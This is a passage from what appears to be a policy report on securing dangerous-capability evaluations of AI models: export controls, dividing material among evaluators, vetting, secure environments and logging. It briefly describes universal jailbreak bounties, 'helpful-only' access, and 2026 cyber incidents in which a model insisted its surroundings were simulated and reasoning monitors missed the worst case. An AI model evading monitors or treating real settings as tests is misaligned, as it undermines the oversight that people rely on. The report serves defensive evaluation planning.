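Strict grades can also delay useful work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the BDL scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. A testing team could make a similar exception for findings that defenders need quickly, such as a software flaw that its maker can fix.

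### What the law already restricts

Developers choose their own grades, but US law limits access to some material whatever grade they give it.

The strictest rules cover nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, or the use of such material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Lawyers call these data "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment of creation, as it did with the Livermore design. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post from the university's technology policy centre, gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A chatbot's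 answer, or an evaluator's correction of it, might fall under the Act in the same way. A company that runs its own open-ended tests on nuclear weapons therefore takes a legal risk as well as a security risk.

Other classified information generally belongs to the government or comes from work done for it, and an official has decided that its release would damage national security. A company's own biology transcripts don't become classified merely because they are dangerous. But if an agency supplies a classified scenario, evaluators need clearances and a reason to see it, and the records must stay on approved systems. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, launched a cloud environment for "Secret/Restricted Data", a label that combines a classification level ("Secret") with a legal category ("Restricted Data"). Developers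 could mark their own files similarly, with one label for harm and another for legal limits.

Uncleared evaluators may not know what the government considers dangerous. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to powerful new models. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers.

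Export controls matter most for foreign evaluators. They cover non-public technical information about listed items, including military equipment and some pathogens and chemicals. Sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rules largely exempt published information, and they do not treat permanent residents as foreign. A textbook fact that a model repeats is therefore probably exempt, but sharing an expert's unpublished correction with a foreign colleague might require a licence.

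In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to models as well. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. It warns that a deemed export could also occur when foreign staff reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or automated agent.

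The government lifted the restrictions within weeks. But Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned only to US-based organisations the government had approved (Associated Press, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). A developer that relies on foreign evaluators could therefore lose them mid-test.

Governments can restrict access by request as well as by law. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that by October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

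Foreign and uncleared evaluators can still work on harmless proxy tasks, published material and scores shown without the text being scored. The developer should decide with its lawyers which material these evaluators may see before giving them access, since it can't undo the disclosure once they have read something.

### Dividing by domain, stage or role

A compartment is a portion of the material open only to named people who need it for their part of the work. Test managers can divide the material into compartments by domain, stage of an attack, or role.

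Dividing the material by domain takes little extra effort, since few virologists also judge exploits. But it offers limited protection, because a biologist may still see an entire biological route.

If managers divide the material by stage, one pair of experts might handle design while another handles release, and neither pair sees a whole plan. How much this helps depends on what the experts already know, because someone who could carry out every stage but one needs to learn only the missing stage. Managers can reduce this danger by assigning experts to the stages they know best, where they have the least to learn from the model.

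Evaluators can divide the work by role. Prompt writers elicit the outputs, and judges decide whether the outputs would work. An integrator then combines the results into a finding about the model, and can often do so without reading the prompts or outputs. Judges may not need to see the prompts, but they need to know how much expertise the prompts contained, or they will credit the model with the prompt writer's knowledge.

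Prompt writers' access is harder to restrict because they get better answers by reading a reply and challenging it. A writer who never sees the outputs will probably understate what the model can do. But writers can usually work without seeing the judges' verdicts.

Smaller compartments also require more people. Suppose two experts could run an entire six-stage test, or 12 could run it with two on each stage, and each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking what they know. With two experts, the chance that the whole route leaks is about 2 percent. With 12, the chance that at least one stage leaks rises to about 11 percent, but the chance that all six leak is negligible if the leaks are independent. If all 12 keep their notes in one shared account, however, a single break-in exposes the whole route.

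### Six stages, each passed in 80 percent of attempts

Division by stage can also hide how often the model completes the whole attack, which is the result that matters most. If an attack has six stages and the model passes each one in 80 percent of attempts, an integrator who receives only the six totals cannot tell how many attempts passed every stage.

If success at each stage is independent of the others, the overall success rate is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. If the same attempts pass every stage, the rate is 80 percent. If the failures fall on different attempts, it could be close to zero, because 100 attempts would produce 20 failures at each of the six stages, or 120 in all, which is enough for every attempt to fail at least once.

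More generally, for *n* stages with pass rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the overall rate is at most the smallest pass rate and at least *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1), or zero if that sum is negative. Here the sum is 4.8 − 5 = −0.2, so the totals allow any overall rate from 0 to 80 percent. A developer whose threshold is 20 or 50 percent cannot tell from them which side the model is on.

The integrator can calculate the overall rate without reading any outputs. Each attempt keeps the same number at every stage, and each judge reports only a pass (P) or fail (F) under that number. The table shows ten invented attempts.

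| Attempt | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | P | P | P | P | Yes |
| 2 | F | F | P | F | P | P | No |
| 3 | P | P | P | P | P | P | Yes |
| 4 | P | P | P | P | P | P | Yes |
| 5 | P | F | F | P | P | F | No |
| 6 | P | P | P | P | P | P | Yes |
| 7 | F | P | F | P | F | P | No |
| 8 | P | P | P | P | P | P | Yes |
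| 9 | P | P | P | F | F | P | No |
| 10 | P | P | P | P | P | F | No |
| Passes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Every stage has an 80 percent pass rate, and the overall rate is 50 percent. A real test would need many more attempts. Even with 100 attempts, an observed rate of 26 percent would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 18 to 35 percent.

The method works only if each number refers to one continuous attempt, in which the model builds on its own earlier answers. If the team tests each stage separately from a prepared starting point, attempt 7 at the first stage is unrelated to attempt 7 at the fourth, so matching them by number is meaningless.

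The rows are also sensitive, because a thief with both the rows and the transcripts could pick out the attempts that passed. A records custodian can reduce this risk by labelling the transcripts with different codes at each stage. The custodian keeps the key, converts the judges' reports to common numbers, and sends the integrator only the finished rows.

### How Anthropic and a nuclear agency divided the work

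Anthropic and the NNSA divided sensitive material between them. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

After a year of testing, the two organisations began to develop a classifier that could recognise worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. In its August 2025 account, Anthropic explains that the NNSA could not share classified information and the company could not share its users' conversations.

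The NNSA gave Anthropic example prompts and a list of indicators that distinguish potential weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic used the indicators to build the classifier and the examples to generate synthetic prompts, which were invented for testing and contained no users' conversations. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the "harmful" and "benign" labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

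This arrangement limited what the government's verdicts could reveal. A "harmful" label confirms that a question is worrying, but not that any technical answer is correct. The labels still show roughly what the agency considers harmful, so a large enough set of them could become sensitive.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. If there were exactly 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of 219 harmful ones and made no mistakes on the 81 benign ones. With so few benign prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 percent.

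False alarms matter much more in ordinary use, where conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it found false alarms, including some set off by conversations about news from the Middle East. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well but gives no detection rate for real traffic.

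Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. But the Livermore experiment suggests that a model could be dangerous without secrets in its training data. Outsiders cannot judge how much Claude would have helped, because the red-teaming took place in a classified setting.

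Dividing work between organisations also makes each depend on the other. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reports that in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of Energy said it was reviewing all its contracts with the company. If such a partnership ends, the company keeps its classifier but loses access to the people who know why the indicators matter and when they need to change.

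### Catching what separate compartments miss

Judges who each see only one part of a plan may miss a mistake that is visible only when the parts are considered together. If a plan contains a scaling error like those in Mythos 5.1's answers, a judge who sees only a later stage might find its quantities sensible, not knowing that the earlier stage could never supply them. The judges would then approve every stage of a plan that would fail as a whole.

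Dividing the material among evaluators can also hide danger. An answer that looks useless at one stage may solve a problem at another, and a judge who knows only the first stage will give it a low score. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a comparable problem when it assessed conversations one at a time and wrongly flagged some of them. A tool that summarised several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless.

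Pass/fail rows show whether each stage succeeded but not whether the stages fit together. One remedy is for each judge to write a short statement of what their stage requires and what it produces, without explaining how. A different reviewer then compares the statements for each pair of adjacent stages. A six-stage test needs five comparisons, and no reviewer has to see a complete plan. Judges also need a private way to tell the integrator that an answer might matter outside their stage.

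Sometimes a person still has to read whole attempts, and the developer can decide beforehand when. Suppose its threshold is a 20 percent success rate. If the rows show that only 5 percent of attempts pass every stage, mismatches between stages can only lower that figure, so nobody needs to read further unless a judge has flagged an answer that could make a failed attempt succeed. If the rows show 50 percent, one cleared reader could examine ten of the attempts that passed. If the stages fit together in only three of them, the estimate drops to 15 percent. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the estimate is uncertain and the reader may need to check more. The developer should choose this reader with particular care, because they will learn more than anyone else in the test.

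## Choosing and vetting the evaluators

A developer has to trust some people with the dangerous parts of the material, however carefully it divides that material. It chooses them based on skill and vetting, which means checking their identity, background, interests and reliability before and during access.

### Who does the work

Developers' own employees, such as the science fellows who worked on Mythos 5.1, do some of the testing. They are the easiest evaluators to supervise, and their employer already knows something about them. But few AI companies employ specialists in every relevant field, and outsiders have reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own product.

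Specialist firms and academics fill some of the gaps. Amazon (2025) used three outside groups to evaluate its Nova models. A team at Deloitte, formerly the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, asked 30 questions about biology and then probed the worrying answers further. Nemesys Insights ran radiological and nuclear exercises in which eight experts, in two teams, built threat plans over six hours. The Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University tested chemistry. Amazon chose these partners partly because they had done similar work for other AI developers. Such experience is useful, but it also means that a few people probably see dangerous outputs from several companies' models, and no single developer controls how much hazardous knowledge they accumulate.

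SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, works for both companies and governments. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes its pre-release assessments for leading developers, a research contract with the US government and a role in a contract for the EU's AI Office. SecureBio's AI team tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of its members were new by the end of the year.

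Governments also have their own evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI also draws on a taskforce of experts from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories among the founding members, along with the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has a chemical and biological team.

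Bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, bring in participants the developer may never have met. In OpenAI's biology programmes, the flaw is a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model past its safeguards on every question in a set. Participants attack the protected model and do not receive reduced-safeguard access, but anyone who succeeds still sees answers the developer wanted to block and has a method others might pay for.

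### Why a good judge could also be a good attacker

In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* with deep experience of pathogens and the ability to tell scientifically meaningful outputs from those that merely sound plausible, with laboratory experience an advantage. An attacker would want the same abilities. Errors in raw output that would mislead an ordinary thief give little protection against an evaluator who misuses it, because finding those errors is the evaluator's job.

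Developers can't solve this problem by choosing less capable people, who would misjudge which plans are good. But experts have the least to learn from the model in their own field, so developers should consider what an applicant would learn from the assigned material as well as whether the applicant seems trustworthy.

### What each check can find

Laboratory biosecurity offers a detailed public model for these checks. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* covers people who want to work with Tier 1 agents, the pathogens and toxins that US regulators consider most dangerous. Most of its checks also suit AI evaluators.

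An identity check uses documents, address history and visa status to confirm that applicants are who they claim to be. The later checks depend on it, because a clean criminal record is irrelevant if it belongs to somebody else. It does not show what a correctly identified person intends to do.

The next check covers employment, education and publications. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests confirming degrees with the university and professional licences with the body that issued them. This catches invented credentials, and publications help show whether the applicant has the necessary skill. But a virologist who intends harm may have a real doctorate and an excellent publication record. In cybersecurity, some skilled people have neither, so a thin record is weak evidence against an applicant.

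Sanctions lists name people and organisations that a government forbids others to deal with. US law also bars nine categories of "restricted persons" from access to the regulated pathogens. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, these include fugitives, members of terrorist organisations and people acting for governments that the United States has designated as supporters of terrorism. Screening people against these lists and categories finds only those whom the authorities have already identified.

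Conflict-of-interest checks cover outside jobs, investments, funders and foreign ties. An evaluator who also advises a competitor might pass on results, and one who owns shares in the developer might play down a danger. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its findings and discloses other relevant conflicts in its reports. These rules address bias more than theft, and they rely on people declaring their interests honestly.

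References can reveal problems that official records miss. The Federal Select Agent Program recommends asking referees about the applicant's judgement, unusual behaviour towards colleagues, conflicting allegiances and anything that might make the person vulnerable to coercion. But applicants usually choose their own referees, who may know little about their private lives or be reluctant to harm their careers.

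A criminal record check can reveal past violence, fraud or theft. It also lets the employer test the applicant's honesty by comparing the record with what they disclosed. The guidance counts openness about an old offence in the applicant's favour and an attempt to hide it against them. It advises employers to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it matters for the work. The check cannot identify someone who has never offended or never been caught.

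A security clearance combines many of these checks and also draws on government records that private employers cannot search. The UK government's *National security vetting* describes the main levels. Each level includes the checks in the row above it.

| Level | Checks it adds | Typical access | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Ordinary government information | Not a formal clearance |
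| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Security questionnaire, all convictions, Security Service (MI5) records | Places or information of value to terrorists | After 10 years, or 5 for some contractors |
| Security Check (SC) | Credit and financial history | Regular access to Secret material | After 10 years, or 7 for some contractors |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Full review of finances, detailed interview, interviews with referees | Regular access to Top Secret material | After 7 years |

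The full DV process can find debts, hidden relationships and inconsistencies in a person's story that a document check would miss, but it can't predict a grievance that begins three years later. Someone's circumstances can also change in the seven years between reviews, although the responsible department can order an earlier review.

A confidentiality agreement sets out what evaluators must keep secret and lets the developer sue if they don't, but it does not detect misconduct. The agreement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. The threat of a lawsuit may restrain people who are careless or want to boast. It would hardly stop someone planning mass murder, but such people are probably far rarer. An agreement this broad could discourage an evaluator from reporting a danger that the developer has ignored, so it should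 allow reports to the authorities.

Vetting should continue while a person has access, because trustworthy people can change. The Federal Select Agent Program gives three examples of dangerous insiders: an infiltrator who poses as a legitimate researcher, an employee whom outsiders coerce or manipulate, and an employee who turns to misuse after a major life event. Checks before access have a fair chance of finding the infiltrator, but coercion and life events often come later. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must therefore give staff ways to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The program also suggests annual performance reviews and regular checks on whether each person still needs access. Employees are more likely to report their own difficulties if they won't lose their jobs for it, so the program encourages laboratories to let people give up access temporarily, for example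 during a long illness.

This part of the model transfers less well to AI testing. An evaluator hired for two weeks will leave before any annual review. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments FAQs* defines access as possessing an agent or being able to obtain it. A laboratory can end that access by changing the locks, but a developer who closes an evaluator's account cannot take back what the evaluator has read. Repeating the checks only prevents further exposure, so the checks before access matter more than in a laboratory.

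### Screening 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to become evaluators and one is malign, meaning they intend to misuse the material. A check catches 80 percent of malign applicants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average it flags 0.8 malign applicants and about 50 honest ones, so a flagged applicant has only a 1.6 percent chance of being malign. The check is still useful because it lowers the chance that an accepted applicant is malign from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700.

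The developer could add a second, equally accurate check that errs independently of the first. The outcome depends on how the developer combines the two checks.

| Rule | Chance of catching the malign applicant | Honest applicants rejected | Chance that a rejected applicant is malign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 50 | 1.6% |
| Reject if either check flags the applicant | 96% | 97 | 1% |
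| Reject only if both checks flag the applicant | 64% | 2 or 3 | 20% |

Rejecting applicants for any single flag becomes very wasteful as the number of checks grows. With eight such checks, the developer would reject about a third of honest applicants. If only 20 virologists in the pool had the right expertise, the developer would lose about seven of them.

The extra protection would also be smaller than the table suggests, because real checks miss some of the same people. A malign applicant with genuine qualifications, no convictions and no known terrorist links would pass the employment, criminal and sanctions checks. If half of the malign applicants whom the first check misses have nothing suspicious in their past, further background checks can't raise the catch rate above 90 percent. A different kind of check, such as an interview or reports from colleagues, is a better addition than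 another search of official records.

A flag should normally lead to a closer look. The Federal Select Agent Program calls this a "whole person" assessment, which considers favourable information and mitigating circumstances as well as the worrying facts. An investigator who clears most flagged applicants will reject far fewer honest people but will also clear some malign ones, as in the last row of the table. The developer can limit the damage by giving only material from the lower danger grades to applicants about whom doubts remain.

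All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Malign evaluators are presumably so rare that no employer could measure how many a check catches. The proportion of malign evaluators probably varies with the method of recruitment, since a developer who invites ten known specialists is less likely to attract an infiltrator than one who advertises to strangers. At 1 in 1,000, a randomly chosen group of ten has about a 1 percent chance of including someone malign, and the single check reduces this to about 0.2 percent. Halving the group would halve that chance.

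### The anthrax letters of 2001

The anthrax letters are the best-known case of suspected insider misuse in a laboratory. In autumn 2001, somebody mailed at least four letters containing anthrax bacteria in the United States. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that they caused 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, whose job gave him access to the bacteria. Ivins died in 2008 and never stood trial. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

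The scientific evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Investigators had linked the letters to a flask of anthrax in Ivins's laboratory. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the FBI identified the strain correctly, but that the scientific evidence was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. According to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), David Relman, vice chair of the review committee, told reporters that the evidence supported a link to the flask but did not prove it. The committee's doubts concern the laboratory evidence, not the rest of the FBI's case.

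The case is still informative about vetting, even for someone who doubts that Ivins sent the letters. A federal judge had asked a panel of mostly psychiatrists to study Ivins and suggest how to prevent such attacks. Lawfare reports that the panel found his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* quotes the panel's conclusion that the information was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who had pursued it. But the panel knew of the accusation when it read the file, and warning signs are easier to see in hindsight.

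Several checks on Ivins failed. The Washington Times (2011) reports that he did not disclose his illness on medical forms and that officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggests that colleagues and relatives may also have been reluctant to report him. According to CBS News, the Army had run its own background checks on laboratory workers at Fort Detrick since at least 2001. The Army granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009.

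In 2012 HHS, the US health department, created the Tier 1 category and required laboratories to assess staff before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards. These requirements add to an earlier FBI check. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* explains that the FBI looks for people the law bars from access, and that the programme uses the result to decide whether to authorise access. The laboratory's own assessment can find problems outside the legal categories. Those categories include anyone an authority has committed to a mental institution, for example, but not someone who seeks treatment voluntarily, as Ivins reportedly did in 2000.

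Developers should not reject people just because they have had psychiatric treatment. Most people with such a history are no danger to anyone, so this rule would exclude many safe people. It would also give evaluators a reason to avoid treatment or hide it, which would make self-reporting less useful. The panel criticized the failure to pursue specific signs of danger in one person's record.

### What organisations require now

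Government bodies publish the most about their vetting. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* requires DV clearance for every post in its chemical and biological team. The institute sponsors applicants who don't yet have clearance, and they must keep it to stay in the job. NIST has published less about how CAISI vets individuals. However, several agencies that supply CAISI's experts routinely employ people with clearances, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

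Companies publish less about how they vet individuals. Amazon says it chose its contractors for their industry standing, previous work and contributions to safety standards, but does not describe how those firms vetted the people who saw the outputs. Anthropic says it approves each user's access to its model environments individually. Its suppliers must follow a code of conduct on legal compliance, labour rights, sourcing and data protection, and those that hold its data must also undergo independent security audits. These rules help secure accounts and companies but do not show whether a particular contractor's employee is trustworthy. A developer should ask for evidence of individual checks, because some firms that supplied Anthropic with human feedback on its models screened people weakly.

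SecureBio publishes detailed rules on independence. Besides its limits on funding, it keeps control of its methods and analysis, publishes its own reports, and takes legal advice on rules such as export controls. It withholds hazardous material from its reports, but developers cannot remove results merely for being unfavourable. These rules protect the honesty of the assessment, but a dishonest employee could still break them.

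Bug bounties require the least from applicants. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten biology and chemistry questions. It accepted applications for three weeks and also invited people from a vetted list of trusted testers. The April 2026 version kept the same reward but used only five questions, all on biology. In July OpenAI made it a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, must already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a confidentiality agreement if OpenAI accepts them.

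Light vetting is easier to justify for a bounty than for reduced-safeguard access, since anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a public model. But OpenAI decides who may join the programme and work on its questions. A sensible compromise would be to let a wide range of people look for jailbreaks and have a few vetted employees read the answers that successful jailbreaks produce.

### Whether evaluators need security clearances

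The best argument for clearances is that some knowledge of real threats is classified. An uncleared biologist can judge whether a plan would work, but may not know which methods terrorist groups have tried or what stopped them. Cleared evaluators can compare a model's answers with this information, and agencies such as the NNSA can also share secrets with them when the work requires it.

Clearances also bring stronger legal penalties, but mainly for leaking official secrets. Leaking classified information is a crime that can lead to prison, while breaking a confidentiality agreement usually leads only to a lawsuit. If a cleared evaluator leaks a company's unclassified biology transcript, the clearance does not by itself make the leak a crime.

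The main drawback is a smaller pool of experts. Applicants for DV usually need years of UK residence, though AISI's own pages differ on how many. Its general advert for the chemical and biological team requires at least five of the last ten years, while its virologist advert suggests around ten. Elsewhere, AISI tells applicants that DV usually requires more than ten years of residence, and that CTC and SC usually require at least two. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but a leading virologist who moved to Britain four years ago would fail the residence test for this team on any of the DV figures. An older advert, from when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute, limited a chemical and biological post to UK nationals.

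Clearances also take time. DV includes interviews with the applicant and referees, and a developer with a few weeks to test a model before release can't easily wait for them. An academic can't get cleared in advance and then offer to help, because a sponsoring organisation has to request the clearance. UK Security Vetting tells applicants that the sponsor owns the clearance, and the sponsor must report when the person leaves or no longer needs it. Government jobs can also exclude experts for practical reasons. AISI wanted its virologist to work at least nine days a fortnight and spend three days a week in the London office, which would be hard for someone who runs a university laboratory.

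Another drawback is that cleared evaluators may have to leave out the evidence behind their conclusions or get official approval before they publish. Outsiders then have to trust the result, as they do with the NNSA's tests of Claude. SecureBio's public reports, by contrast, include its methods and scores but omit hazardous details.

Requiring clearances for every evaluator would probably make tests worse, especially in biology, where the right specialists are few and come from many countries. Ivins's clearance in 2004 is also a reason not to treat a clearance as proof that someone is safe. Clearances are worth requiring when the work depends on classified information, or when one person must see complete routes to a weapon and the developer can wait for the deeper checks.

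In a test like Heron's, uncleared specialists could judge the outputs for the stages they know best. A cleared official could then compare their findings with classified threat information and tell the developer only whether that information would change the conclusion. The developer would get most of the benefit of the classified knowledge, and its best virologist could take part without ten years of residence.

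## Setting up a secure place to test

The secure evaluation environment consists of the accounts, machines, networks, rooms and logs used for testing. It has to guard against dishonest people whom vetting missed and against accidents that vetting does not prevent, such as an honest evaluator losing a laptop or pasting a transcript into the wrong window. It can limit what evaluators copy, but not what they remember. Most of its restrictions also make it harder to test well, and a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

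### Accounts and reduced-safeguard access

Each evaluator needs their own named account. If six people share a login, the developer can't tell who asked about a weapon outside the assignment, and it can't remove one person without locking out the rest. Named accounts do little harm to test quality, although some evaluators may try fewer unusual prompts when their name is attached to each one. Telling evaluators beforehand what would count as misuse helps.

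Passwords and API keys (strings of characters that let a program use the model) should expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists temporary accounts that disable themselves among the controls AI companies could borrow from other industries. However, an expired key can interrupt a long test. Anthropic reports that single runs took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work in several cyber tests that went wrong in 2026. To avoid interruptions, the machine that runs the test can renew the key automatically while the evaluator is still authorised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the key should stay outside the environment in which the model works, which also keeps it from the model.

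Access with reduced safeguards needs tighter limits. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could get help with a cyberattack from a "helpful-only" model, which answers without refusing. The developer can limit this access by person, domain and date. For example, a virologist's account might have the biology classifiers off and the cyber classifiers on. But refusal training is part of the model itself, so a helpful-only model will answer in every domain unless a classifier blocks it.

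Limiting evaluators' access by domain can hide a capability. A biology task that involves writing software may set off the cyber classifier, and a judge may then record the blocked answer as a failure by the model. The system should mark blocked answers separately from failures, and a supervisor should be able to widen an evaluator's access the same day.

Limits on time and the number of attempts can also hide a capability. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo and AISI, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, a team limited to 20 attempts has a 36 percent chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts, the chance is below 1 percent. The developer should therefore base the end date and the quota on what the test requires, and rely on monitoring to catch misuse in the meantime.

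### Devices, networks and rooms

A managed device is a computer that the testing organisation configures and can lock or erase remotely. It prevents hazardous text from reaching an evaluator's personal cloud backup and keeps out unapproved software, including AI assistants that send screen contents to another company. But experts lose their usual tools, and a protein designer working with unfamiliar software may get less out of the model. The team can ask its experts which programs they need and install them before the test begins.

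Copy and export limits keep the AI outputs on a server, where evaluators read them through a remote session. The system blocks downloads, printing and pasting into other windows, and a checker must approve anything that leaves, as in a trusted research environment. These limits prevent bulk copying, but someone can still retype the text or photograph the screen. They also slow evaluators who want to check an answer with their own analysis software, unless the team has installed that software in the environment.

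Network isolation blocks every connection except the one to the model, which prevents accidental uploads. It also prevents leaks through web searches, because the search company receives each query, and a series of queries can show which route to a weapon the testers are exploring. Isolation probably reduces test quality more than any other control, since real attackers have the internet and a model without web search may perform worse in testing than it would for an attacker. The team can store copies of useful web pages inside the environment, but someone has to choose the pages, and the collection becomes sensitive for the same reason as the Livermore bibliography.

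For the most dangerous material, evaluators can work in a room without phones, smart watches or personal computers, which prevents photographs and recordings. Charnock and colleagues report that other industries routinely use on-site reading rooms and escorts. But evaluators have to travel and keep set hours, so some of the best specialists will decline.

The table below shows one reasonable way to match controls to the danger grades set out earlier. Each grade keeps the controls of the grades listed above it.

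| Danger grade | Controls added |
|---|---|
| 0 | Named accounts |
| 1 | Expiring credentials, managed devices |
| 2 | Reduced-safeguard access limited by person, domain and date; reviewed exports; network isolation |
| 3 | A room without personal devices |

Since unread answers take the grade of the most dangerous plausible answer, the assigned prompts determine which controls an evaluator needs.

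### What to log

If an evaluator opens 300 transcripts the night before leaving, the developer will learn of it only from a log. But a log of every prompt and answer puts the material from every compartment in one place, so a thief who breaks into it gets the whole test.

The simplest option is to keep the full text and let a few security staff read it. They can investigate suspicions quickly and may notice misuse that no software would catch. They also see more hazardous material than any evaluator, so they need at least as much vetting. If one of their accounts is stolen, all of the text is exposed.

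Another option is to keep only automated flags. Software scans each exchange, records an alert if something looks wrong, and discards the text. This leaves little to steal, but the software finds only what its designers anticipated, and nobody can check the exchange later. When Anthropic tried new monitors on records of its 2026 cyber incidents, the monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the most worrying case. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors also classified them as simulated. Anthropic had discovered the incidents by searching stored transcripts, which would not have been possible with flags alone.

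The developer can also encrypt the full text so that no single person can open it. A common method splits the key among three people, any two of whom can recover it. The software treats the key as a number *K*, picks a random number *r*, and gives the three holders *K* + *r*, *K* + 2*r* and *K* + 3*r*. If *K* is 42 and *r* is 17, they receive 59, 76 and 93. The first two holders recover the key by doubling 59 and subtracting 76. One share alone doesn't reveal the key, because every possible key fits it with some value of *r*. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint of the key. If one share is lost, the other two holders can still recover the key. But two dishonest holders can open the text together, and the procedure is too slow to stop misuse while it is happening.

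Combining these methods works better than using any one alone. An automated monitor checks each exchange as it happens and can end the session, and the full text goes into the encrypted log. When the monitor flags something, two people open the relevant part of the log. They also open a random sample of sessions, because the monitor misses some misuse. If an evaluator misuses five sessions and the reviewers open 10 percent of all sessions, they have a 41 percent chance of opening at least one of the five.

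Security staff also need a separate activity log that records who connected, when, which files they opened and where the network traffic went. It contains almost no hazardous text, so staff can review it every day. Blocking and logging need separate switches, because an internal-use flag that turns off both leaves no record of how people used the unprotected model.

### When neither side will hand over its secrets

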